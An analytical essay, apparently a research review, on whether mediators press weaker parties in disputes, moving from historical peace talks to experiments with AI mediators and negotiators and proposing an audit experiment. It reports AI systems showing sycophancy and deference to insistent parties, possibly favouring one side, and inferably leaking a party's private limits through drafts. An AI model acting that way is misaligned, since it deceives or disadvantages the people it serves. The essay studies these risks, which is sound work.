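A yes-or-no variable for manipulation does not record which side the mediator pressured. Beardsley uses the Lebanon war of 1982 to show that a strong mediator can achieve what the United Nations could not. The United States sent troops to Lebanon and temporarily suspended military aid to Israel, much the stronger side. This counts as manipulation, but so would a threat against only the Lebanese government.

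Success rates can't show which side mediators usually threaten. In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, the chance of agreement was 38% after a threat against B, the weaker side, and 34% after one against A. Mediators who threatened B nine times out of ten would get agreement about 37.6% of the time, compared with about 34.4% if they threatened A that often. This difference of about three percentage points is too small to detect in 44 crises, even though B gets 10 fewer points in any agreement after a threat against it than after a threat against A.

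Beardsley tested a related question, whether mediators use manipulation more when the parties are unequal. He expected them to, because a dominant side loses little by fighting and may need outside pressure. In the crisis data, the coefficient for the difference in the parties' capabilities was 2.3 with a standard error of 3.0, and in SHERFACS it was 0.8 with a standard error of 2.1. Neither is distinguishable from zero. The crisis estimate rests on only 95 cases, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected. Even a clear positive result would not have shown which side mediators pressure, and Beardsley's reasoning was that the stronger side would need it.

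The weakest parties may also be missing from the data. Clayton (2013), in *Relative rebel strength and the onset and outcome of civil war mediation*, compared the strength of each rebel group with that of the government it fought between 1946 and 2004. Stronger rebels were more likely to force the government into mediation and eventually to win some form of settlement. Beardsley similarly found that crises between very unequal states were less likely to get a mediator. Bercovitch and Jackson had found mediation more common between unequal states, so it is now less certain that mediators get a disproportionate share of unequal disputes. If Clayton is right, the weaker sides in these studies are stronger than weak parties in general, many of which never enter mediation.

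Clayton's finding also fits the worked example, where B gained more from being able to hurt A than from being able to hold out. Strong rebels can hurt a government, which may be why they get settlements more often.

Most of this evidence is old, since the main datasets on leverage and bias end between 2001 and 2006. Recent work focuses on how rarely mediation succeeds. In a chapter of *Peace Mediation in an Era of Normative and Institutional Collapse* (2026), edited by Seán Deely, Svensson reports fewer peace agreements, fewer ceasefires and fewer negotiations started by mediators. Meanwhile, the number of active armed conflicts involving a government has reached 61, the most since 1945. In a 2025 conference paper, Svensson, Magnus Lundgren and Desirée Nilsson ask whether mediators have become unwilling or unwanted. Either change would alter which disputes get mediators, so older estimates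 of leverage's effects may no longer hold.

A dataset that could test the accusation would list every threat and reward in each mediation, whom it targeted, and who would have carried it out. It would also estimate what each side could expect without a deal. Clayton's measure of relative strength is a start, but a side's military strength is not the same as what it could expect without a deal.

Coders would also have to decide which actions count as pressure and which as help. Svensson describes how Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' capacity to take part in peace talks in Sri Lanka, which made the two sides less unequal but led many Sinhalese to see Norway as the rebels' friend. He notes that treating the two sides identically can undermine the weaker one.

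The hardest part of building a dataset on mediators' pressure would be finding out what they said in private. Researchers who build mediation datasets rely heavily on news archives, which record Eisenhower's televised warning to Israel but would have missed Holst's letters to Peres. They would find public quarrels with strong allies much more easily than quiet pressure on weak parties, so the first version of the dataset would probably make mediators look fairer than they are.

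## How AI mediators and negotiators treat unequal parties

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an AI mediator presses the weaker side. The closest studies measure whether the parties agreed and how they felt about it, or how AI negotiators do without a mediator. For such a test, researchers could run the same dispute twice with the strong and weak positions swapped, and keep every message, including the private ones that datasets on human mediators miss.

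### AI tools in diplomacy

Most AI tools now used in peace mediation help the mediator's own staff. The UN's political department (DPPA) says its innovation team trains political officers to use generative AI to analyze conflicts, prepare briefings and combine information. A speaker quoted by UNSSC, the UN's staff college, said AI should be used for repetitive tasks, with judgment and diplomacy left to people. CMI's *"Digital peacemaking" terminology* (2026), a guide from the mediation organization Martti Ahtisaari founded, also describes AI as a tool for human practitioners.

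The UN also uses digital tools to consult the public. One is Remesh, which UNRCCA (2026), the UN's center for preventive diplomacy in Central Asia, describes as a multilingual and anonymous dialogue platform. In 2020 the UN envoy for Yemen used it to ask hundreds of Yemenis about a ceasefire and the political process. A UN DPPA project list includes a digital conversation that a UN mission held with 460 people in October 2025. Such consultations can give a mediator the views of people who are not at the talks, but the mediator still decides what to do with those views.

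Less is publicly known about foreign ministries' use of AI. *Peacebuilding and AI* (2025), a paper from an Oxford project, lists people from the German, British and American foreign ministries among the participants in its discussions, along with staff from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. This shows that the ministries are interested, but not which tools they use. An AI assistant inside a ministry would serve only that ministry's delegation. AI systems that mediate between two sides seem to exist only as research prototypes.

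### An AI mediator between a buyer and a seller

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared AI mediators with human ones in 164 online disputes over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund because they thought the seller had sent the wrong jersey, and each had posted a bad review of the other. In every dispute, a person played the seller and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the buyer. Some pairs had a GPT-5 mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

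The AI mediator's instructions were to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. It could step in when talks stalled or when one party made unreasonable demands. It could also see how much each party cared about each issue, which few human mediators know for certain.

Someone walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties agreed. The AI mediator calmed the sellers more than the human mediators did and suggested trade-offs far more often, after 38% of the disputants' messages compared with 7%. It was what Zartman and Touval call a formulator, and a mediator that keeps proposing terms has many chances to favor one side.

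Sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a human one when the two sides' priorities differed most and there was more to gain from trading. Buyers also appeared to score more, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of favoritism toward sellers, and because the roles never changed, any such effect could also come from the seller being human. The experiment could not have shown pressure on a weaker side, because both sides scored zero if the talks failed.

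### Simulated disputes

Other researchers replace the human disputants with AI agents, which lets them run many more disputes. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web for real conflicts and turn them into 40 scenarios, five of them international. They kept only scenarios that ended in impasse all three times they were run without a mediator. Each party had private priorities and a fallback in case the talks failed. The mediator saw only the public background and the conversation.

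An AI judge rated how far the parties agreed on each topic, and the ratings were averaged into a score *S* between 0 and 1. The mediator's contribution is

consensus gain = 100 × (*S* with mediator − *S* without) / (1 − *S* without).

The best of the eight models closed about a third of the gap between the score without a mediator and a score of 1. For example, raising the score from 0.4 to 0.6 would close a third of the gap.

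This measure doesn't show which side made concessions. In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, A and B would score a perfect 1 whether they agreed on 80 to 20 or on 60 to 40. But the judge also recorded each party's position whenever a topic came up, so the same transcripts could show which side moved, and perhaps whether that side had the worse fallback.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also scored consensus, using six cases written for negotiation courses. When every party was competitive, consensus rose by about 7 percentage points without a mediator and by almost 11 with one designed to notice emotional and communication problems. When every party avoided difficult topics, it rose by more than 17 points without a mediator but only 13 or 14 with one. All the parties in a given simulation had the same style, so the experiment never put an assertive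 party against a yielding one.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated the mediation of 330 civil disputes from China and gave one randomly chosen party a particular style. The usual success rate was 82%. It fell to 29% when one party was competitive and rose to 88% when one party was accommodating, which meant that party put the other side's interests first. Choosing the party at random was a useful control because it kept the style from always going to the same kind of party, such as the tenant.

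When every party was accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded, yet the parties were slightly less satisfied than usual. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. They averaged satisfaction across the parties and did not report each party's terms, so their results do not show whether a lone accommodating party fared worse than the others. The mediator had to propose a solution based on the facts and the law, which may have given such a party some protection.

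AI agents may also shift their positions more easily than real disputants, because a simulated landlord has no house to lose and a simulated rebel leader has no followers who might turn on him.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It looked for common ground among small groups of citizens on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked.

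Each participant wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted possible group statements, for example 32 of them. Another model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Participants saw the leading statements, voted on them and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the participants voted again.

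The rule for combining rankings affects how much a minority counts. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. Four of them give the first statement 7 and the second 6, while the fifth gives the first 1 and the second 4. The first statement wins an election by four votes to one, and it also wins by 29 to 28 if the system adds up the ratings. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating would choose the second. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used rules of these last two kinds.

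An advantage of elections is that exaggeration does not help. If the fifth person claimed to rate the second statement 7, that statement would win on total ratings by 31 to 29 but still lose the election by four votes to one. This protects a group from its most insistent member, but it also hides how strongly a minority objects.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Tessler and colleagues write that the first statements weighted minority views in proportion to the minority's size, and that the revised statements gave those views more than proportional weight.

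The participants' own opinions, however, moved toward the majority. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that this also happened in groups where the human mediator's statement won, but not when people shared their opinions without a mediator. Mediation therefore seems to have caused the shift, whether the mediator was human or AI. A minority could be well represented in the statement and still move toward the majority's view.

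A minority in a discussion group is also not a weaker side in the sense used for peace talks, because nobody in these groups would have suffered if they had failed to agree. The election works poorly with only two parties, because if they prefer different statements the result is a tie.

An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues that the system turns deliberation into "optimizing statements for agreement" and loses the friction through which people come to understand each other. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that designers can adjust the voting rule to strengthen minority voices. *Habermolt* (2026) moves further from direct discussion by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing for several rounds takes more time than most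 people have.

### AI negotiators with good and bad alternatives

Some experiments make one side weaker but have no mediator. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house with copies of themselves. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In some versions one side had a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and in others it had a bad alternative and little time. The researchers gave these advantages and handicaps to the buyer and the seller in turn, a control that the mediation studies lack.

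| Which side was unusual | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |

The table shows median prices when the agents also had details about the house. A strong seller should get more than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less. Only one of the eight comparisons fit this pattern (GPT-4.1-mini as the buyer). Five showed no difference, and in two the weak side got a better price.

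In the table, the buyer in the GPT-4.1-nano tests paid the highest possible price whether its position was weak or strong. Exchanging the positions matters because a researcher who tested only a weak buyer might have blamed the price on its weakness.

Even with this control, an experiment on mediators would also have to run the same pairs without a mediator, because a weaker side can expect poor terms whether or not a mediator presses it. Researchers could then find the mediator's effect by comparing what the weaker side gets in each case, counting failed talks as well as agreements.

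The house-price results came from small models from 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that larger models get better deals both as buyers and as sellers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood the information but did not reliably use it to get better terms, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A party that opens modestly may therefore do badly even if it has good alternatives to a deal.

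### Stronger and weaker AI representatives

A party can also be at a disadvantage because its AI representative is worse. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In two of the marketplace's four parallel versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

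For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The model fairly clearly caused them, since assignment was random and the comparison used identical items. Yet people rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

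These were friendly sales among colleagues, but a delegation with a low-quality assistant might also fail to notice what it was losing. It could then complain about a mediator who had treated both sides the same way, or not complain at all.

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), AI agents played 1,049 games in which one asked for something the other held, and every agent played both roles. After the researchers removed the agents most likely to exaggerate the gap, the agent holding the resource accounted for 22% of the outcome and the one asking for 4%. The holder's position resembles that of a government that already controls disputed land, but the percentages reflect how much each side's behavior matters, whether the holder is generous or stubborn.

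Evidence on aggressive bargaining is mixed. In Anthropic's marketplace, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices after the researchers controlled for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a large tournament between AI agents, those instructed to be dominant claimed more value within the deals they made, while warm agents made more deals. Competition between agents can also change the results. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament that includes nine negotiators built on language models, one agent of another type, trained only in isolated negotiations, found far fewer partners once rivals were competing for the same scarce demand.

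### Deference to whoever is speaking

Language models often agree with their users more than they should, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An AI mediator with this tendency might side with the more insistent party. This could be the weaker party, since a desperate delegation may argue harder.

Small differences in wording can change how much a model defers. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model gave sycophantic answers 93% of the time under a casual prompt, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under one framed for an expert. An AI mediator might therefore treat two delegations differently because they write in different styles. Repeated pressure can also make a model defer, although *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) finds that larger models resist it better.

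Evidence on rank is more limited. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) simulated conversations between people of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. Most models adapted their wording to each other roughly as people do, but the difference between high- and low-status speakers was smaller. Because these results concern wording, they are weak evidence of whether a model would concede territory to a stronger party.

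Almost all of this research involves one user and one assistant, but a mediator hears from both sides. *PARROT* (2025) summarizes a study in which 11 models affirmed users far more than people did and often endorsed incompatible moral claims. A mediator with this tendency, talking to each side in private, might tell both that they were right. This would favor neither side, but it could make both less willing to compromise.

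Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, found some evidence of deference in an AI mediator. They had 38 students prepare for a quarrel between roommates by talking alone with either an AI system or a professional mediator. About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. Afterward, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while the others rated them as less important. When Bergen and Kraus told the AI to be less validating and to challenge vague answers, its rate of affirmation fell to 17%, so instructions can reduce at least this kind of deference.

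The system also estimated the students' priorities more accurately than the human mediators did, and wrote a report on each student for a human mediator to use later. Such a report could help a mediator find a good trade, but it could also reveal where a party might yield, the kind of information Norway passed to Israel about Arafat.

Some researchers have built AI systems to help the weaker members of a group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", in randomly assigned roles. In one version, the AI raised its own objections to the majority's view. In another, the junior could also send it objections in private, which it reworded and posted as its own. The juniors participated more in the discussion when they had this private channel, but they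 felt less safe and less satisfied.

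## Whether an AI assistant seeking agreement would press the weaker side

Human mediators have pressed weaker parties because they wanted an agreement, knew privately where a party might yield, or needed to keep the stronger side involved. Some also served a government with its own interests, or controlled aid or troops. An AI mediator could easily have the same aim and the same private knowledge. Whether the other causes apply to it depends mostly on who runs it.

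### The aim of agreement

In the earlier example, A expects 60 of the 100 points without a deal and B expects 15. A mediator that wants only agreement takes 17.5 points from B's opening demand and 7.5 from A's. The arithmetic is the same whether the mediator is a diplomat or a program. An AI told to secure agreement might instead propose the midpoint between the two demands. But developers who rewarded it in training for every agreement might teach it to press whichever side yields more readily, even if no instruction mentioned pressure.

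AI negotiators already reach agreement more easily than they divide the gains evenly. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested several models on 160 bargaining tasks. Claude's deals left almost no possible gains unclaimed in 21.2% of cases, but they also gave each side a reasonable share, meaning roughly 28% of the gains or more, in only 8.5%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 14.5% and 8.1%. These negotiators had no mediator, but a mediator judged only by whether the sides agreed would have no reason to correct the lopsided deals.

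*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tend to make concessions to get their proposals accepted, while people care more about fairness. A negotiator with this habit gives up its own side's points, but a mediator would give up points belonging to one of the parties, probably the one that objected less.

The wording of instructions can also favor the stronger side. Hale and Gratch told their mediators to consider stepping in if one party made demands that the other "can't possibly meet". In a dispute between unequal parties, an AI could easily judge a demand unreasonable because the stronger side refuses it.

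### What the AI knows about each side

Bergen and Kraus point out that an automated mediator can talk privately with every party at the same time. It could therefore learn much more about each side's limits than a diplomat who shuttles between delegations.

This knowledge need not harm B. If the AI knew both limits exactly, and each side would accept anything better than its limit, any split between 80–20 and 60–40 would bring agreement. The AI could then give B nearly 40 points without risking the deal. But if the AI knows more about B's limit than about A's, the safest proposal gives B little more than its limit. A delegation without experienced lawyers may well tell the AI more than its opponent does.

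An AI can also reveal a secret without repeating it. If B says in private that it could accept 20 points and the next draft offers exactly 20, A can guess what B said, much as Holst's letter showed Peres where Arafat might yield. A rule against quoting private messages would not prevent this.

### Who runs it

Like a human mediator, an AI told to get an agreement has a reason to placate the side that can most easily leave. That side can also insist on a different system, and the ministry or company that supplies the AI wants to keep its role. Unlike Holst in 1993, however, the AI has no election campaign or prestige of its own to think about.

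The sponsor writes the AI's instructions, chooses the documents it consults and can change both quickly. CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* warns that AI outputs reflect power dynamics and political agendas, and that mediators should not treat them as neutral. Arafat knew that Norway was close to Israel, but a delegation would find it much harder to detect a sponsor's preference in instructions it never sees.

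An AI has no arms or food aid to withhold, so it can warn a party but cannot carry out a threat, though it may draft for someone who can. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian envoy whose talks with Steve Witkoff preceded the 28-point plan for Ukraine, told a Moscow conference that he used AI to analyze drafts of a peace agreement. According to 24 Kanal's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), he said that one could ask AI how to make the agreement reflect Russia's position more fully and how to argue better for Russia's concerns.

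This is ordinary advocacy, and Ukraine can use AI in the same way. A mediator with leverage could go further and ask an assistant which weapons shipments a dependent party would miss most. The assistant would then make a threat to withhold them more effective, even though only the government could carry it out.

### Equal concessions

Suppose the AI follows a different rule and asks A and B for equal concessions. As in the original example, B then receives 32.5 points instead of 27.5, and the chance of agreement falls from about 26% to about 22%. Averaged over failed talks as well as agreements, B's result rises by about half a point and A's falls by about 1.6. B's leaders might therefore prefer this rule, but A's would not. About four more disputes in every hundred would also go unsettled, and in a war civilians would bear much of the harm.

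A developer or sponsor should not make this choice for the parties, but will do so by default if nobody raises the question. The parties could choose the rule when they agree to mediation, and their agreement could also state what the AI is trying to achieve. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that several mediation firms already disclose their use of AI in such agreements, and that mediators who do so have met no resistance.

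Consent would not fully solve the problem, because A could refuse to attend unless the rule suited it. The mediator should at least publish the rule and explain its likely effect on the chance of agreement. The mediator could also use the UN's existing consultation tools to ask civilians how much risk of failure they would accept for better terms.

Another weakness of equal concessions is that a side can improve its terms by asking for more at the start. The table compares this rule with two others and shows what happens if A opens by demanding 90 points instead of 80. The percentages are the chances of agreement.

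| Rule | A opens at 80 | A opens at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of agreement | 72.5 to 27.5 (26%) | 72.5 to 27.5 (17%) |
| Each side equally likely to accept | 70 to 30 (25%) | 72.5 to 27.5 (17%) |
| Equal concessions | 67.5 to 32.5 (22%) | 72.5 to 27.5 (17%) |

By opening at 90, A takes back everything B gained from equal concessions. Agreement becomes less likely, but A's average rises slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2 points. Under the other two rules, the higher demand would lower A's average. B could not use the same tactic with these numbers. If B opened at 55 instead of 45, equal concessions would leave A with 62.5 points, so close to A's walk-away value that the chance of agreement would fall to 7%. So a rule meant to protect the weaker side may be easier for the stronger side to exploit.

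The mediator could measure concessions from each side's legal claims instead of its opening demands, but the parties would then argue about the law. Making each side equally likely to accept looks like a better compromise in this example, because B gains 2.5 points and the chance of agreement falls by only about one percentage point.

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) describes a system that wrote compromises between positive and negative views of how safe or welcoming a place was, using feedback on whether each compromise was equally close in feeling to both views. People strongly preferred the results. But these disagreements involved no walk-away values, and in a peace mediation a desperate party might sound satisfied with very little.

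### Other protections

Simply telling an AI to be fair may have unpredictable effects. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), AI agents representing automated and human-driven vehicles bargained over road space in 135 trials. Giving the agents fairness goals changed whether they agreed and how they divided the road. When only one side had such a goal, the effect depended on which side had it. Agents with knowledge of traffic could also interpret fairness as meeting different safety needs rather than giving up space.

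A rule of equal disclosure would stop the AI from telling one side more than the other, which the Norwegians did at Oslo. But if the AI told both sides the truth about each other's military strength, a strong side might learn that it could refuse an even split. A safer rule is to reveal where a party might yield only if that party gives permission, as Sadat did with Carter at Camp David. The operator could also keep private interviews from the system that writes the drafts, though the drafts would then be less likely to suit both sides.

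The weaker party could have its own AI adviser to check drafts and write counterproposals. At Oslo, this might have given the PLO some of the legal help it lacked. The quality of the adviser would matter, however, as it did in Anthropic's marketplace. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers with weaker models paid about 2% more than buyers did when both sides had strong models.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic AI service, or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. In peace talks, a mediator could pay for equally good advisers for both sides, provided the mediator could not read either side's conversations with its adviser. Even an excellent adviser would not raise B's walk-away value unless it helped B find another source of support.

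Auditors could examine an AI mediator's conduct directly, because its operator can save every message. Researchers waited more than 30 years for many of the private papers from Oslo. With the saved messages, an auditor could compare what the AI asked of each side and look for warnings that it gave to only one.

Parties also want confidentiality, which some tools protect by deleting data. A presentation on the website of UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on trade law, describes a mediation tool called MAIA that deletes data after five minutes of inactivity. Deletion protects the parties from leaks but leaves an auditor nothing to read. A body that both sides trust could instead keep the messages sealed and publish only totals, such as the number of concessions the AI requested from each side. The audit would not cover other parts of the mediation, such as threats officials might make by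 telephone. Even so, audits seem the most important of these protections, because without them it is hard to tell whether the others work.

### Whether AI would reduce the pattern or spread it

AI might help weaker parties because they often have little support now, as Arafat's telephone talks in English and the late Arabic text at Abuja showed. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that language models can translate and summarize immediately so that people can take part in their own languages. An AI could also explain a clause patiently at any hour.

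An AI's operators could test it on many practice disputes before using it in a real one. If it pressed weaker parties, they could change its instructions and test it again. Nobody could have tested Holst or Zoellick this way. An AI could also follow a published rule for dividing concessions even when a powerful delegation complained, as long as the AI's sponsor did not change the rule.

One argument that AI would spread the habit of pressing the weaker side is that a popular system could bring it to thousands of disputes at a time, while a human mediator can work on only a few. The weaker side might also be slower to object to pressure from an AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, records hopes that AI mediation would be neutral and support vulnerable people. A weak party with such hopes may accept from an AI a warning it would have questioned from a foreign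 minister.

There is a little evidence that AI mediators are better at drafting terms than at paying attention to fairness. Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare an AI's simulated mediations of 20 disputes with versions written by other experts. They preferred the AI's preliminary solution in ten cases and the human one in two. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human mediator in five cases and the AI in two, and saw no difference in the rest. Twenty cases are too few to establish a difference in fairness, but an AI that drafts well could be persuasive even when its terms are lopsided.

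The hopeful case is convincing only if operators test their systems for unequal pressure and let outsiders check the results. A mediator that mainly wants a signed agreement has little reason to do either, so parties and donors would probably have to require both.

### An experiment that could settle the question

In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, written after a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds call for evaluations designed specifically for mediation. Such evaluations do not have to score agreement. In 2025 IFIT, an institute that works on peace negotiations, scored six models' advice on conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico by standards such as due diligence and disclosure of risks. It judged that all six gave dangerous advice.

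A test of whether the assistant presses the weaker side would keep the dispute fixed and swap which party is weaker. Suppose East and West are arguing over a river. In half the runs, East will lose half its harvest if the talks fail and West will lose a twentieth. The other runs swap these losses. The history, the opening demands and the order of speaking stay the same.

| | Request when weaker | Request when stronger | Difference |
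|---|---|---|---|
| East | 17 points | 9 points | 8 points |
| West | 13 points | 5 points | 8 points |

In these invented results, the AI asks more of East than of West in comparable positions, perhaps because East's claims are more extreme. But it asks each country for 8 more points when that country is weaker, and this difference would be the evidence that the AI presses the weaker side. Researchers have used a similar method to look for other kinds of bias. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, a guide to AI in dispute resolution, describes a test in which an AI suggested a higher salary, $82,485, when given a name like Todd.

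The experiment should also vary the AI's instructions. Liu and colleagues describe several mediation styles that researchers could assign separately, including a settlement-focused style and a facilitative one. If the 8-point difference appeared only when the AI was told to reach agreement, that instruction would be the likely cause. In other runs, researchers could hide the walk-away values from the AI or give it a sponsor that controls aid to one side.

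Simulating the parties with AI models makes this hard to test. Shah and colleagues found that AI negotiators with bad alternatives to a deal still opened with extreme demands, and conceded more when they were strong. A mediator that pressed whichever party was yielding would then press the stronger one. Researchers could avoid this by scripting the parties' replies, so that the weaker side is stubborn in some runs and yields readily in others, and then repeating the main comparison with human participants.

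For each private message, researchers would record any concession the AI mediator requested, any warning it gave about failure and anything it disclosed about the other side. They would check whether the warnings were true and whether both parties received them. Totals alone could mislead, because some AI mediators talk much more than others. The eight that Yun and colleagues tested spoke on between 15% and 32% of the parties' turns. *CC-Mediation* (2026) offers measures of how far a person's position shifts over the rest of a conversation after a mediator speaks. These could show whether the pressure worked.

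Satisfaction ratings would be a poor substitute for these records, because raters in Chen and colleagues' study agreed only weakly on how satisfied the parties were. Agreement was 0.36 between the AI judge and legal experts and 0.34 among the experts, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Such an experiment is feasible, since Chen and colleagues ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations. If new instructions made the system treat weak and strong parties alike, operators could simply adopt them. Operators should keep the system out of talks between unequal parties if the difference in treatment persisted under every instruction tested.
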